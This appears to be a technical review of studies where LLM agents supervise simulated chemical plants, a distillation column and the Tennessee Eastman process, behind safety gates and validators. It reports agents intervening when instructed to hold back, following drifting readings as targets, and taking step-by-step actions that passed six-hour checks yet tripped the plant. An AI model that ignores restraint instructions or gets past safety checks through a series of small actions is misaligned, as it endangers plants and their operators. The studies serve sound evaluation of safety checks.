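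An engineer can watch for such changes with the method of Chauvin and colleagues, which uses prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a small change in the model shifts how often the model picks each one. Hourly checks would cost about half a dollar per endpoint per year. They show only that something has changed, so the plant then has to repeat its own tests to learn whether the change matters.

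### Wording that leaves the meaning unchanged

The remaining cause is the prompt. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that spacing, delimiters and the order of options alone moved earlier models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models still react to wording. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on problems written in eight versions with the same meaning. The most stable model gave invariant responses in 79.6% of cases, and larger models were often less stable.

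In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tested ten models on about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Paraphrases and synonyms produced inconsistent answers almost 20 percentage points more often than changes of order or format. The agents usually took the same first action and diverged in their reasoning from the second step on, so checking only the first action would miss the problem.

The effect isn't universal. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose what to protect, found that its results held across 262 paraphrased prompts, though it tested only certain kinds of paraphrase. Rabanser and colleagues found large differences between models and modest improvement in the latest ones.

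In a plant, ordinary software usually writes the prompt from a fixed template, which removes most variation in wording. The prompt still varies when an engineer edits the template, an update changes the order of the sensor readings, or an operator types a request. It also varies with the readings. A thermometer may give 60.01 °C in one cycle and 60.02 °C in the next, so the model receives different text. Batch-invariant inference guarantees the same answer only for identical text. Rounding the readings to the precision that matters makes identical prompts more common, but a value near a rounding boundary can still round up in one cycle and down in the next.

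### A day of decisions

Small rates of disagreement add up. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose each matches a reference run with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. This is close to the rate at which function calls survived a change of batch in the test by Qi and colleagues. The probability that the whole day matches is

0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.055

On average, about three decisions a day would differ. For a 50% chance that all of a day's decisions match, each decision would need a probability of matching of about 0.9976.

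Real decisions are not independent. If the agent chooses a different setpoint at noon, the tank is at a different temperature at 12:05 and the next prompt differs too, so one early mismatch can lead to many later ones. Some causes affect a whole day at once. If the host served the wrong model on one day in a hundred and every decision matched on the other days, each decision would still match 99% of the time, but 99% of days would match in full. But if every day included a few near-ties, perhaps at each shift change, there might be no day on which every decision matched.

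The calculation also counts every mismatch equally. A setpoint of 60.1 °C instead of 60.0 °C would hardly matter in the heated tank, whereas a command to drain it would.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Matching the reference is of little use if the reference is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, although most plants would prefer it to the one that always fails. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also treats consistency and safety as separate properties.

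While choosing a model, Rosenthal found that a 49-billion-parameter version of Nemotron reproducibly pushed the column to purify its products more than the target required. Moving the model to a host with full numerical precision fixed a separate fault, in which it cut its answers short, but it still could not stay coherent over several steps. Its error was 1.234 on a scenario where two other models scored 0.000 with the same prompt. Tests with single questions had not revealed the weakness.

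Repeatability does make such errors easier to find and fix. An engineer can reproduce the error, change the prompt and see whether it disappears, and tests before start-up are a better guide to what the agent will do afterwards. But repeatability also removes one defence, because taking the majority answer from several runs can filter out some random errors but not a mistake that a deterministic agent repeats every time.

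### Checking proposals instead of repeating them

Some designers reply that proposals can vary as long as every accepted one is safe, which a fixed check outside the model can ensure. If the heated tank may run between 55 and 65 °C, 58 and 62 °C are both harmless, and the check rejects 90 °C however the model arrived at it. Engineers can test the check thoroughly because it is ordinary software.

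Rosenthal's safety gate simulates the next 30 minutes under each of the model's proposals and tests the result against nine limits. It always gives the same verdict for the same plant state and proposal. Under some disturbances, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run and kept the original target, and the measured error was then identical to the last bit across all ten seeds. The results matched because the model's varying proposals no longer affected the plant, which also means the model was contributing nothing to its control.

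This reply is persuasive for hard limits that the check can test one proposal at a time, but weaker for slow drift. In some of Rosenthal's runs, the agent moved its target a little at each step, and the early steps satisfied all nine limits. When the gate intervened, it fell back on the last accepted target, which had already drifted. This kept the column within bounds but did not bring it back to specification.

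A fixed check can also make the same mistake every time. At one operating point, the gate rejected the column's own specification in all 50 runs, because the specification lay exactly on a limit and the controller overshot it slightly. Proposals that pass a check also aren't necessarily equally good. Setpoints of 58 and 62 °C may both be safe but differ in energy use or product quality, and an engineer comparing two batches would have to account for differences caused by the model's choice of setpoint.

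## A simulated distillation column: language-model setpoints with and without a safety gate

In a July 2026 preprint, Rosenthal separates the effect of an LLM agent from that of its safety gate by running the same simulated distillation column with neither, with the agent alone, and with both.

### A column with two coupled purities

In a distillation column, vapour from the boiling mixture rises through a stack of stages while liquid runs down. The light component, which boils more easily, collects at the top, and the heavy component collects at the bottom. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of this liquid leaves as the top product, and the rest, called the reflux, flows back down the column. A reboiler at the bottom evaporates part of the liquid there, producing a flow of vapour called the boilup.

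The simulation is a Python version of Column A, a 40-stage model that Skogestad documented for other researchers in *MATLAB Distillation column model ("Column A")* (1996). Under normal conditions, the column receives 1 kilomole of feed per minute, half of it light component. The top product should contain 99% light component and the bottom product 1%. The two product flows control the liquid levels, which leaves reflux and boilup to control the purities. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) describes this arrangement as the conventional choice for distillation columns.

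These flows are difficult to set because each affects both products. More reflux purifies the top product but makes the bottom one less pure, as Wolfram's *Dual Product Control of a Binary Distillation Column* explains for a mixture of benzene and toluene. More boilup does the opposite.

A mass balance shows how sensitive the column's purity is to the difference between boilup and reflux. Each minute, 0.50 kilomoles of light component enter the column, and 0.50 kilomoles of product should leave at the top. Once the levels have settled, the top flow equals the boilup minus the reflux. If the boilup rises by 0.01 kilomoles per minute and the reflux stays the same, the top flow rises to 0.51. It can still contain only 0.50 of light component, so its purity cannot exceed 0.50/0.51, or about 98%. Raising boilup and reflux by the same amount leaves the product flows unchanged and makes both products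 slightly purer. To make both products purer, a controller therefore has to raise the two almost equally, and a small error in the difference can outweigh the intended effect.

Engineers measure this interaction with the relative gain:

λ = (effect of reflux on top purity with boilup fixed) / (the same effect with bottom purity held constant)

Without interaction, λ is 1. In Column A it is about 36, so reflux has only a thirty-sixth of its usual effect on the top purity when a second controller holds the bottom purity constant. An industrial case study in *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (2022) uses a λ of 12 as the threshold for a problematic pair of variables.

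### Four arrangements of controllers

The simplest of the four arrangements has two PID controllers, one for each purity, with fixed targets. In the second, a linear MPC controller replaces them and sets reflux and boilup. The third adds an LLM agent that can change the MPC controller's two purity targets every five minutes. The fourth adds a safety gate between the agent and the MPC controller. All four use the same level control, disturbances and random seeds.

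Both conventional arrangements are strong baselines. Rosenthal chose the PID settings by comparing several tuning methods. With normal feed, MPC beat PID in all five test scenarios, with a total error of 0.122 compared with 0.836 for PID.

However, MPC's linear model of the column is accurate only near the operating point for which the software calculated it. Rosenthal varied the penalty on abrupt moves (the weight R in the MPC cost function) by a factor of up to 1,000, and no setting worked well both at the normal operating point and away from it. The comparison with the agent uses 100 times the original penalty, which was the best setting away from normal conditions among those that still beat PID in at least three of the five normal scenarios. With this setting, MPC still failed at one corner of the test range, where the feed rate is low and changes in reflux and boilup have almost indistinguishable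 effects.

### One five-minute cycle

Each decision of the gated agent goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary code writes the measured purities, reflux, boilup, feed conditions and accumulated error into a prompt.
2. The LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the main experiment, returns a target for each purity and a reason.
3. Fixed rules check the answer. The targets must be physically possible, for instance, and the top target must be higher than the bottom one. If the answer fails, the model gets at most two more attempts. After that the software repeats the last accepted targets, or ends the run if there are none.
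4. The gate copies the complete state of the simulated column and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed stays as it is. It tests the result against nine constraints on purities, liquid levels, flows and the range of the actuators. If the copy breaks one, the gate substitutes the last targets it accepted and logs the constraint and the size of the violation. If it has not accepted any yet, the run ends.
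5. A rate limiter spreads out the change in the targets, and the MPC controller moves reflux and boilup to meet them.

The 30 minutes cover six of the agent's cycles, but the gate tests each proposal as if the agent kept it for the whole period. It cannot test what the agent will propose next.

Rosenthal set a target of 60 s or less for the whole decision in 95% of cycles, and timed 600 cycles for each arrangement. PID and MPC needed less than a second. Rosenthal plots the agent's times but does not state in the text whether they met the target. A cycle can include three model calls, so meeting the target would leave an average of less than 20 s for each, because the gate's simulation also takes time. An agent that answers in 60 s and acts every 300 s has an effective delay of about 210 s, counting half the interval as before. Halving the response time would shorten this delay by only a seventh,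 because most of it comes from the interval.

### Opposite results on two tasks

The experiment scores each run by its integrated absolute error (IAE), which adds up the distance from the specification over time:

IAE = ∫ |actual composition − specified composition| dt

For example, if the top product is 98% pure instead of 99% for 60 minutes, it contributes 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. The reference is always the operator's specification, even when the agent sets a different target.

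The main comparison covers 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition that differ from normal conditions. Rosenthal tested two tasks at each. In target acquisition, reflux and boilup start at their normal values, which are wrong for the new feed, and the column has to reach the specification. In disturbance rejection, the column starts on specification and the feed then changes. The agent ran each scenario ten times with different random seeds. The table gives 95th-percentile errors, which only the worst 5% of results exceed.

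| Task | MPC alone | Agent above MPC | Agent's error relative to MPC's | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target acquisition | 162.08 | 58.55 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Disturbance rejection | 0.38 | 3.90 | 10.2 | 16.0 |

Before the agent ran, Rosenthal set 0.50 as the upper limit for a strong result and counted anything above 0.67 as a failure. For target acquisition, even the upper end of the confidence interval was within the strong range, but the agent clearly failed at disturbance rejection.

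The difference makes sense given that the agent changes the controller's targets. In target acquisition, the MPC controller works from a poor model and can go badly wrong if it aims directly at the specification, so a supervisor that chooses intermediate targets can help. In disturbance rejection, the right target is already set and MPC is good at holding it. The agent mostly needs to leave the target alone, but it often changed it.

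The ratio makes the favourable result for target acquisition look more impressive than it is. Even if an error of 58.55 is a total over five one-hour scenarios, it means an average deviation of about 0.2, in a column whose products should each contain only 0.01 of the wrong component. The worst runs were therefore far from the specification with either arrangement. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs also broke down. If the error figures exclude those runs, as they excluded runs that ended early in the gate experiment, the ratio overstates the agent's advantage. The comparison also omits nonlinear MPC and MPC that changes its settings with the operating point, either of which might remove the weakness that the agent benefits from.

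In a smaller experiment at the normal operating point, the agent also gave setpoints directly to the PID controllers, with no MPC in between. A plant might use this arrangement to avoid the cost of installing and maintaining MPC. The agent's figures are medians of ten runs.

| Disturbance | PID alone | MPC alone | Agent above MPC | Agent above PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate +20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
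| Feed rate −20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| Light component in feed +10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Light component in feed −10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

When the agent set targets for PID, it completed all 50 runs, but its errors were about two to eight times those of PID with fixed targets. When it set targets for MPC, it did worse than MPC alone in three of the four cases. In the fourth case the error was lower, but the agent had only restated the specification, so its choice of targets cannot explain the improvement.

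Rosenthal concludes that plants should keep MPC for ordinary regulation and use a gated LLM only when the column has to move to unfamiliar conditions. Nobody has yet tested this combination on this column. ENEOS Materials was similarly selective when it used reinforcement learning, a different AI method, to control a real distillation column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action and avoided those where existing control worked well.

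### When the agent follows the drift

Much of the trouble in disturbance rejection came from the supervisor treating a disturbed reading as the new target. For example, if cold water cools the heated tank from 60 °C to 58 °C and the supervisor sets the target to 58 °C, the controller stops correcting. If the temperature then falls to 56 °C, the supervisor lowers the target again, and the tank gets colder while the controller's error stays close to zero.

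The LLM agent sometimes adopted the column's drifting purities as its new targets. This happened most often at an operating point with 20% more feed than normal and 55% light component, when the feed rate rose by a further 20%. In six of ten runs there, the agent adopted the rising level of light component in the bottom product as its new target. In one logged example, the level reached 69%, against a specification of 1%. At a second operating point, with the same feed rate but 45% light component, the agent lowered the top target along with the falling purity until the column collapsed in five of ten runs.

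Runs either avoided the mistake and had a small error or made it and had a very large one, so an average describes the results poorly. At the first operating point, the median error without the gate was 6.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 11.46.

The gate removed the very large errors:

| Feed condition | Median error, no gate | Median error, gate | 95th percentile, no gate | 95th percentile, gate |
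|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% light component | 6.40 | 0.49 | 11.46 | 0.77 |
| 45% light component | 2.41 | 0.51 | 9.48 | 0.60 |

Each row covers ten runs, so the 95th percentile is close to the worst run. An error of 0.77 over an hour is an average deviation of about 0.013, which is consistent with a bottom product held below the gate's limit of 3% light component.

The gate accepted the early drifting targets and later fell back on them, so it did not return the column to its specification. In the runs Rosenthal checked, the column had not returned to within 0.001 of the specification by the end of the hour, with or without the gate.

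In a first set of runs, 7 of the gate's 48 interventions at these two operating points blocked the agent's attempts to return to specification. In one documented case, the simulated correction would have required a negative flow. In a repeat, none of the gate's 47 interventions blocked a return to specification.

Clarifying the prompt worked better than adding the gate. The original prompt asked the model to minimise the error without making clear that this meant distance from the operator's specification, so an agent could read the task as keeping the target close to the plant. Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction and repeated the runs without the gate. The mistake had occurred in six of ten runs at the first operating point and five of ten at the second, and it now occurred in none. At the first point, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The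 median errors fell to 0.126 and 0.100, well below those with the gate and the old prompt. All ten runs at each operating point also became identical, so the earlier variation had come from the model choosing between two readings of its instructions.

This success rests on only 30 runs with one model and one disturbance, at three operating points, and the instruction was written to fix a failure already seen. The main results still use the old prompt, because Rosenthal had committed in advance to keeping it. Some of the tenfold disadvantage in disturbance rejection may therefore come from the ambiguous wording, and only a rerun of the full comparison would show how much. The gate would still be useful with a better prompt, since no engineer can foresee every misreading.

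### What the 590 interventions did

The largest test of the gate consisted of 200 gated runs at four operating points and 50 runs without the gate. The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, nearly a third.

| Effect of the intervention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a different target with the specification | 318 | 54% |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 | 37% |
| Ended the run on its first cycle | 51 | 9% |

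The 318 substitutions reduced the harm the agent did. After a 20% fall in feed rate at the normal operating point, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. After a fall in the feed's light component, the median error was 0.007 with the gate and 0.013 without it.

In 534 of the 590 cases, though, the gate was reacting to a simulated top purity above its upper limit of 99%, which is also the specified purity. After several of the disturbances, MPC settles the top product between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above 99%, and the gate tolerates only 0.0001. The gate therefore rejected the specified purity as a target, as well as worse targets.

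This limit explains why the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals, leaving the LLM without influence, in every run under three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point. The gate stopped the agent's poor proposals in those runs, but it would have stopped good ones too. At most 56 of the 318 useful substitutions can have had another trigger. The 318 substitutions are therefore weak evidence that the gate can distinguish harmful proposals from harmless ones.

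At another operating point, with 20% less feed than normal and 55% light component, the column was unusable with the gate because the target coincided with the limit. In ten ungated runs there, the agent never followed the drift, and its median error was only 0.079. In all 50 gated runs, it began by proposing the specification. The simulated purity rose to 99.048% within the first 0.1 minutes, and the gate rejected the proposal. There was no earlier target to substitute, so every run ended before its disturbance had begun. At the two operating points where the agent behaved badly, the same gate let runs continue within bounds.

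The agent itself caused the remaining early stop. On the first cycle of a run with no disturbance, it proposed 98% and 2% instead of 99% and 1%, and the gate predicted that the bottom product would break its limit. A working plant would normally have an operator's setpoint to fall back on, so the run ended partly because of the experiment's rules.

When Rosenthal examined one disturbance in detail, MPC corrected it almost entirely with extra boilup. This kept the bottom product just within its specification and pushed the top purity slightly above 99%. PID control produced the same pattern, including the overshoot.

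A top product that is 0.05 percentage points too pure usually wastes a little energy and is no danger in itself, but the gate treated it like any other violation. Rosenthal recommends setting the target slightly inside the limit, a margin that control engineers already use and call backoff. The largest measured offset was 0.063 points, so a target of 98.9% with the limit at 99% would have covered it. Rosenthal's second choice is to allow a brief overshoot on the first cycle, and the third is to give the gate a substitute that leads back to the specification. Rosenthal tested none of the three.

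The preprint also reports that the gate intercepted 100% of unsafe proposals. Rosenthal cautions against reading this as a success rate, because the gate uses the same simulated margins that define "unsafe". The figure shows that the logs are consistent, but it leaves out the early drifting targets, which were harmful only in sequence.

### A second model, and only one column

Rosenthal repeated the main comparison with Nemotron-3-Super, the model from the sampling study. The model completed 653 of its 800 runs in disturbance rejection, and its error was 1.7 times that of MPC. This was far lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's factor of 10 but still above the limit set beforehand. The two models ran with different settings, which may explain some of the difference between them.

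In target acquisition, Nemotron completed only 33 of 800 runs, and server faults caused none of the failures. Its error in the completed runs was about a third of MPC's, but Rosenthal does not count this as confirmation because 96% of the runs are missing. Two other models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GLM-5.2, failed to follow the required protocol in all of their trial runs (20 and 10, respectively). There is thus evidence from two models that an LLM supervisor is poor at ordinary regulation, but from only one that it helps in new conditions.

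One of the five scenarios was supposed to raise the top-purity target by half a percentage point, but the software kept the original target, so nothing disturbed the column. The experiment therefore never tested how well the agent follows an operator's new setpoint.

The gate made its forecasts with an exact copy of the simulated plant, an advantage no real plant can offer. A forecast could be wrong only if the feed or the agent's targets changed later. At a factory, the model would differ from the column, and the differences could easily exceed the few hundredths of a percentage point that decided most of the 590 interventions. The column's state would also be uncertain. The simulation provided the composition at every stage, but many real columns have no continuous composition measurement, and their purity is estimated from temperatures.

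## A simulated chemical plant under abnormal conditions

Supervising a whole plant involves more than supervising one distillation column, especially when something goes wrong. Automatic control handles the conditions its designers planned for, and operators take over outside that range. Their work, called abnormal situation management, is to notice the problem, find its cause from readings that may contradict each other, and choose a remedy. Shutting down the plant stops production and is itself risky, because process accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and restarts.

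In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) tested whether LLMs could manage abnormal situations in a simulated chemical plant. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, released the study in August 2026 and revised it in December. The August abstract presented the results as a demonstration of abnormal situation management "without a human in the loop". The December conclusions are more cautious and cover the models' weaknesses as fully as their successes.

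### The Tennessee Eastman process

The simulated plant is the Tennessee Eastman process. Its designers presented it in 1990 to give academics a problem with many of the difficulties engineers meet in industry, according to Larsson, Skogestad and Hestetun in *Self-optimizing Control of a Large-scale Plant*. The designers modelled it on a real process, as Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali note in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, which describes the version Alhazmi used.

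The plant makes two products, G from reactants A, C and D, and H from reactants A, C and E. The reactor's output passes through a condenser and a separator. A compressor sends unreacted gas back to the reactor, and a stripper removes leftover reactants from the liquid product. The plant provides 41 measurements, and a controller can adjust 12 variables.

Without control, the plant soon reaches one of its limits. The reactions release heat, and a hotter reactor reacts faster and releases even more heat, as GlobalSpec's *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* explains. Automatic control of the reactor's cooling water removes this instability, according to the University of Maryland's *Exercise 10 Tuning The Reactor Cooling Water Temperature Loop*. The liquid levels also need control, since they otherwise keep rising or falling. McAvoy and Ye (1994), in *Base Control for the Tennessee Eastman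 Problem*, call levels probably the most important variables in a plant, because no vessel may overflow or run dry. Pressure can also build up slowly, because one feed contains an inert gas that leaves almost only through a small purge stream. An interlock shuts down the plant when reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa. Bathelt and colleagues report that a simulation without any control lasts at most 3.16 hours from the usual starting point.

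### What the models could change

Alhazmi's full conventional control consists of PI loops and two additions from Ricker's *Decentralized control of the Tennessee Eastman Challenge Process* (1996). Composition trims correct the mixture in the plant and keep the product at the required grade, and override loops cut production when the plant gets close to a limit. Reduced control is the same system with both additions switched off.

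Each LLM supervised the plant under reduced control and had no command for moving a valve. It could change nine setpoints within fixed ranges, switch on the trims or the overrides, start an engineer-approved procedure or an orderly shutdown, or do nothing.

The software called the model when an alarm went off and at regular intervals, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. The main model made 468 decisions in 39 runs, so it used all 12 calls every time. Each call went through these steps:

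1. Ordinary software turned the measurements into a summary. For every hard limit it gave the remaining margin and the time until the plant would reach it. It also listed alarms, trends, the state of the controllers and a forecast of what would happen if nothing changed.
2. The model could try out an action in a simulation of the plant.
3. It returned one diagnosis from a list of twelve, and one action.
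4. A validator checked the action against fixed rules, such as the largest permitted step. For setpoint changes and newly activated loops, it also simulated the next six hours and blocked the action if it predicted a trip. After a rejection the model received the reasons and could revise its proposal once.
5. An accepted action took effect three minutes after the call.

In one run, the ratio of A to C in a feed changed after two hours, and the pressure alarm went off at 2.9 hours. The model tested the composition trims in the simulation and then proposed them, and they were active at 2.95 hours. Later it cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under reduced control it tripped after about six hours.

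### Thirteen scenarios and three kinds of controller

| Group | Scenarios | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| No action needed (5) | No disturbance; a step in cooling-water temperature; random changes in feed composition; a production target of 28 m³/h; loss of feed A | Leave the plant alone |
| Danger of a trip (5) | A change in the A-to-C ratio, alone, at 70% of its size, with a reduced supply of C, or with a production target of 30 m³/h; loss of feed A with a production target of 26 m³/h | Prevent the trip |
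| New product grade (3) | Share of G from 54% to 40%, with and without random changes in feed composition; share of G from 54% to 65% | Reach the new grade |

Alhazmi ran each scenario with three noise seeds, for a total of 39 episodes per controller. The seeds changed only the random error in the measurements. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort. The others were the same model at low effort, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Rosenthal also used. None had special training for the plant or saw worked examples.

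The comparison included reduced control, full conventional control and a script of nine rules. Alhazmi based the rules on general alarm-response practice and did not tailor them to the scenarios. The script received the same summary as the models and could take the same actions, subject to the same validator.

| Controller | Trips in 39 episodes | Mean production in 48 h (m³) | Correct final diagnosis | Model cost per episode |
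|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced control | 15 | 754 | – | – |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 1,123 | – | – |
| Nine-rule script | 0 | 961 | 8% | – |
| Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 999 | 67% | $2.32 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 987 | 69% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 1,001 | 38% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 1,058 | 64% | $0.07 |

### Why counting trips was not enough

The main model kept the plant running in all 39 episodes, while reduced control did so in 24. The 15 trips under reduced control were built into the test, because Alhazmi had adjusted the five dangerous scenarios beforehand so that reduced control would trip in every one and full control in none. The model's advantage of 38.5 percentage points is therefore the share of episodes that were dangerous, 15 out of 39.

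The test shows that the models could rescue the plant, but so could a script of nine fixed rules. Both could do so by switching on trims and overrides that engineers had designed for such disturbances. In a separate study of 64 scenarios without LLMs, Alhazmi tried single fixed responses. Switching on the overrides kept the plant running in every case across the five listed families of disturbance. With no response, it kept running in only 9% of the cases with a feed-composition disturbance. An agent could therefore avoid a trip by switching on the overrides, without knowing what was wrong.

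Trip counts also leave out how well the plant ran. Across 64 scenarios, each run with three noise seeds, the script kept the plant running in 191 of 192 runs and full control did so in 189. But the script's runs averaged 38.8 time steps outside the constraints, compared with 3.4 for full control, and produced about 4% less.

In the main experiment, the controllers differed more clearly in production. The models made 6% to 12% less product than full control but 3% to 10% more than the script. In the dangerous episodes, the main model supplied about 19% less fresh reactant than full control. This large reduction kept the plant only 23 kPa further from the interlock, with an average peak pressure of 2,774 kPa instead of 2,797 kPa. Reduced control had the lowest production because it lost the plant in 15 episodes.

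The cheapest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had no trips and the highest production. One run per scenario and seed is too little evidence to rank the models, but the result suggests that this task doesn't require an expensive model.

### Diagnoses that changed

Diagnosis is where the models most clearly beat the script. The main model's final diagnosis was right in 26 episodes and the script's in three. Alhazmi also reports that the main model named a correct cause in all 15 dangerous episodes. That figure counts an episode as correct if any of the 12 diagnoses matched, which is a generous standard. An agent that picked one of the twelve labels at random on each call would succeed in

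1 − (11/12)¹² ≈ 65%

of episodes with one correct label, and more often where two labels count as correct.

By stricter measures, the main model's first diagnosis was right in 10 of 39 episodes, and it reached a correct diagnosis and kept it in 22. GLM-5.2 reached and kept a correct diagnosis in only 10, and changed its diagnosis 2.56 times per episode on average. An operator advised by either model would often have had to decide whether to believe the first diagnosis or the latest.

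A correct diagnosis was not always necessary. Alhazmi trained a conventional classifier on 48 of the 64 scenarios, and it diagnosed only 52% of the other 16 correctly. Fixed responses to its diagnoses still avoided every trip, because the responses worked even when the diagnosis was wrong. Diagnosis would matter more in a plant where no single remedy fits nearly every fault. It also matters to the people who have to repair the cause.

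### Intervening when nothing needs doing

In 15 episodes, reduced control could handle the disturbance and the best decision was to leave the plant alone. The four model configurations intervened in 40 of their 60 runs of these episodes. Sonnet 5 intervened in 9 of 15 at high effort and 7 of 15 at low effort, and the other two models each intervened in 12. The script intervened in 4 of 15. The models intervened even though the prompt included an instruction to show restraint and the summary included an exact forecast of the next six hours without any action.

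Only one of the 40 interventions led to a trip. The others could still reduce production, and in a real plant someone would have to decide whether to reverse them. The distillation agent had a similar weakness, since it often moved targets that MPC was already holding well.

Studies outside industry suggest that models generally tend to act when they should hold back. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, gave 17 models pairs of office-type tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline or query. The models averaged 80.6% on the first kind and 59.1% on the second. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found a built-in bias towards calling tools in all six models they examined. Cancelling this bias by adjusting the models' internal activity made unnecessary calls rarer and only slightly reduced necessary ones. If the same bias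 was present in the simulated plant, it would help explain why a request for restraint in the prompt had so little effect.

People also intervene too early at times, and Alhazmi did not test human operators. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared LLMs with humans in tutoring. LLMs that watched a student solve a puzzle stepped in 94% of the time, on average about a quarter of the way through. Humans stepped in 74% of the time, about three quarters of the way through. With fuller context, the LLMs' rate fell to 71%, so better information can make a model more selective, although the exact forecast in Alhazmi's summary evidently was not enough to do so.

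Software could block the agent from intervening while the forecast looks acceptable. Alhazmi tested a conservative version of this rule with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios. The system ran without handing over to an operator only 41% of the time, down from 100%, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

### Three trips, one step at a time

The models tripped the plant in three of 156 episodes. Each time, the level in the stripper reached a limit, and the actions that led to this had all passed the validator.

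The first trip occurred in a run with Sonnet 5 at low effort, in which the A-to-C ratio changed and the production target rose to 30 m³/h. The model misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve. It switched on the overrides at 2.0 hours, then changed vessel-level setpoints four times. It activated the composition trims, which addressed the real cause, only at 4.6 hours. By then liquid was shifting between vessels, and the stripper reached its upper limit at 11.6 hours. In the same scenario with the same noise, Sonnet 5 at high effort diagnosed the composition problem, activated the trims first and cut production in stages, and the plant kept running. More reasoning plausibly helped, but this is a single pair of runs, and the difference could be due to chance.

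GLM-5.2 caused the second trip by intervening when no action was needed. The feed composition was varying at random, and the reactor pressure was still near normal. The model diagnosed several faults at once and took five actions between 4.0 and 9.6 hours. It switched on both sets of prepared loops, cut production by 25% and moved the reactor and pressure setpoints. The flows downstream began to swing widely, and the stripper ran down to its lower limit at 16.5 hours.

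In the third case, the task was to lower the share of G while the feed composition varied. GLM-5.2 correctly identified the disturbance and activated the trims at 6.02 hours. Half an hour later, it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. The setpoint changes it made in response filled the stripper to its upper limit at 22.0 hours.

The validator missed these failures because its forecasts covered only six hours and tested one action at a time. In the second case, the last action came at 9.6 hours, so a forecast from that point would have ended at 15.6 hours, about an hour before the trip.

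A simpler vessel shows how this can happen. Suppose a tank is 50% full and its outlet valve is already fully open, so any extra inflow stays in the tank. The first action raises the level by 2 percentage points per hour. The six-hour forecast ends at 62%, so the validator passes the action. Three hours later the tank is at 56%, and a second action increases the rate to 4 points per hour. The new forecast ends at 80%, and this action passes too. After another two hours the level is 64%, and a third action increases the rate to 5 points per hour. The forecast ends at 94%, so the validator also passes this action. The tank overflows 7.2 hours after the third action, 12.2 hours after the first.

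A little over an hour after the third action, a new forecast would show the danger, about six hours before the overflow. The agent could still prevent it if it had calls left and chose the right correction. Correction is harder in the Tennessee Eastman plant because unreacted material returns to the reactor and the effects of a change come back hours later. Another quick correction may add to the swings. A longer forecast would help, but it would still assume no further changes by the agent, which made several in all three cases.

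The distillation gate had the same weakness, but the agent there kept moving the same two targets, whereas these agents changed different parts of the plant. A limit on how far each setpoint could move would therefore not have been enough here.

### What happened without the validator

Alhazmi repeated the main model's 39 episodes without the six-hour check, and then without any validator. The plant kept running in every episode both times. This is unsurprising, since in the original runs the six-hour check had never blocked a proposal and the fixed rules had rejected three of 468 proposals, all for steps slightly larger than allowed.

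The main model's record therefore did not depend on the validator, but it may have depended on the rest of the setup. The model could not move valves, it could switch on loops prepared in advance, and it could still test an action in the simulation before proposing it.

The result is weak evidence about whether a plant could do without a validator. Even if the 39 episodes were independent tests, finding none that needed a veto would be statistically compatible with up to about 7% of episodes needing one. They were not independent, because each scenario appeared three times with only the measurement noise changed. Alhazmi also removed the validator only for the model that had needed it least. The validator rejected 10 proposals from Sonnet 5 at low effort, 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 from GLM-5.2.

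The paper is inconsistent about the validator's role in the three trips. It says in one passage that all three occurred with no rejections. In another, it reports that the six-hour check blocked two proposals in the whole study, both from Sonnet 5 at low effort, in the episode where the remaining actions still tripped the plant. The first statement can be right for that episode only if it refers to the actions that were carried out.

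### One more line in the summary

The summary was the models' only source of information about the plant, and a small omission from it had a large effect. The first version gave the margin to each hard limit and the time left before the plant would reach it, but showed the production and grade targets only as numbers next to the measured values.

With this summary, the main model did nothing when the target for G fell from 54% to 40% without any other disturbance. In all three runs the product stayed off target, by an average of 13.6 percentage points (mol%). The model had the target and the measured value, and needed only to subtract. Alhazmi then added a field that gave the difference, in the same layout as the safety margins. With this field, the model activated the trims in all three runs, and the error fell to 0.2 points. Over all nine episodes with a new grade, the average error fell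 from 4.8 to 0.3 points, the same as under full control. The results in the other scenarios did not change.

Counting trips would not have revealed this failure. The plant stayed within its hard limits, so the runs counted as successes even though the product was far from the requested grade.

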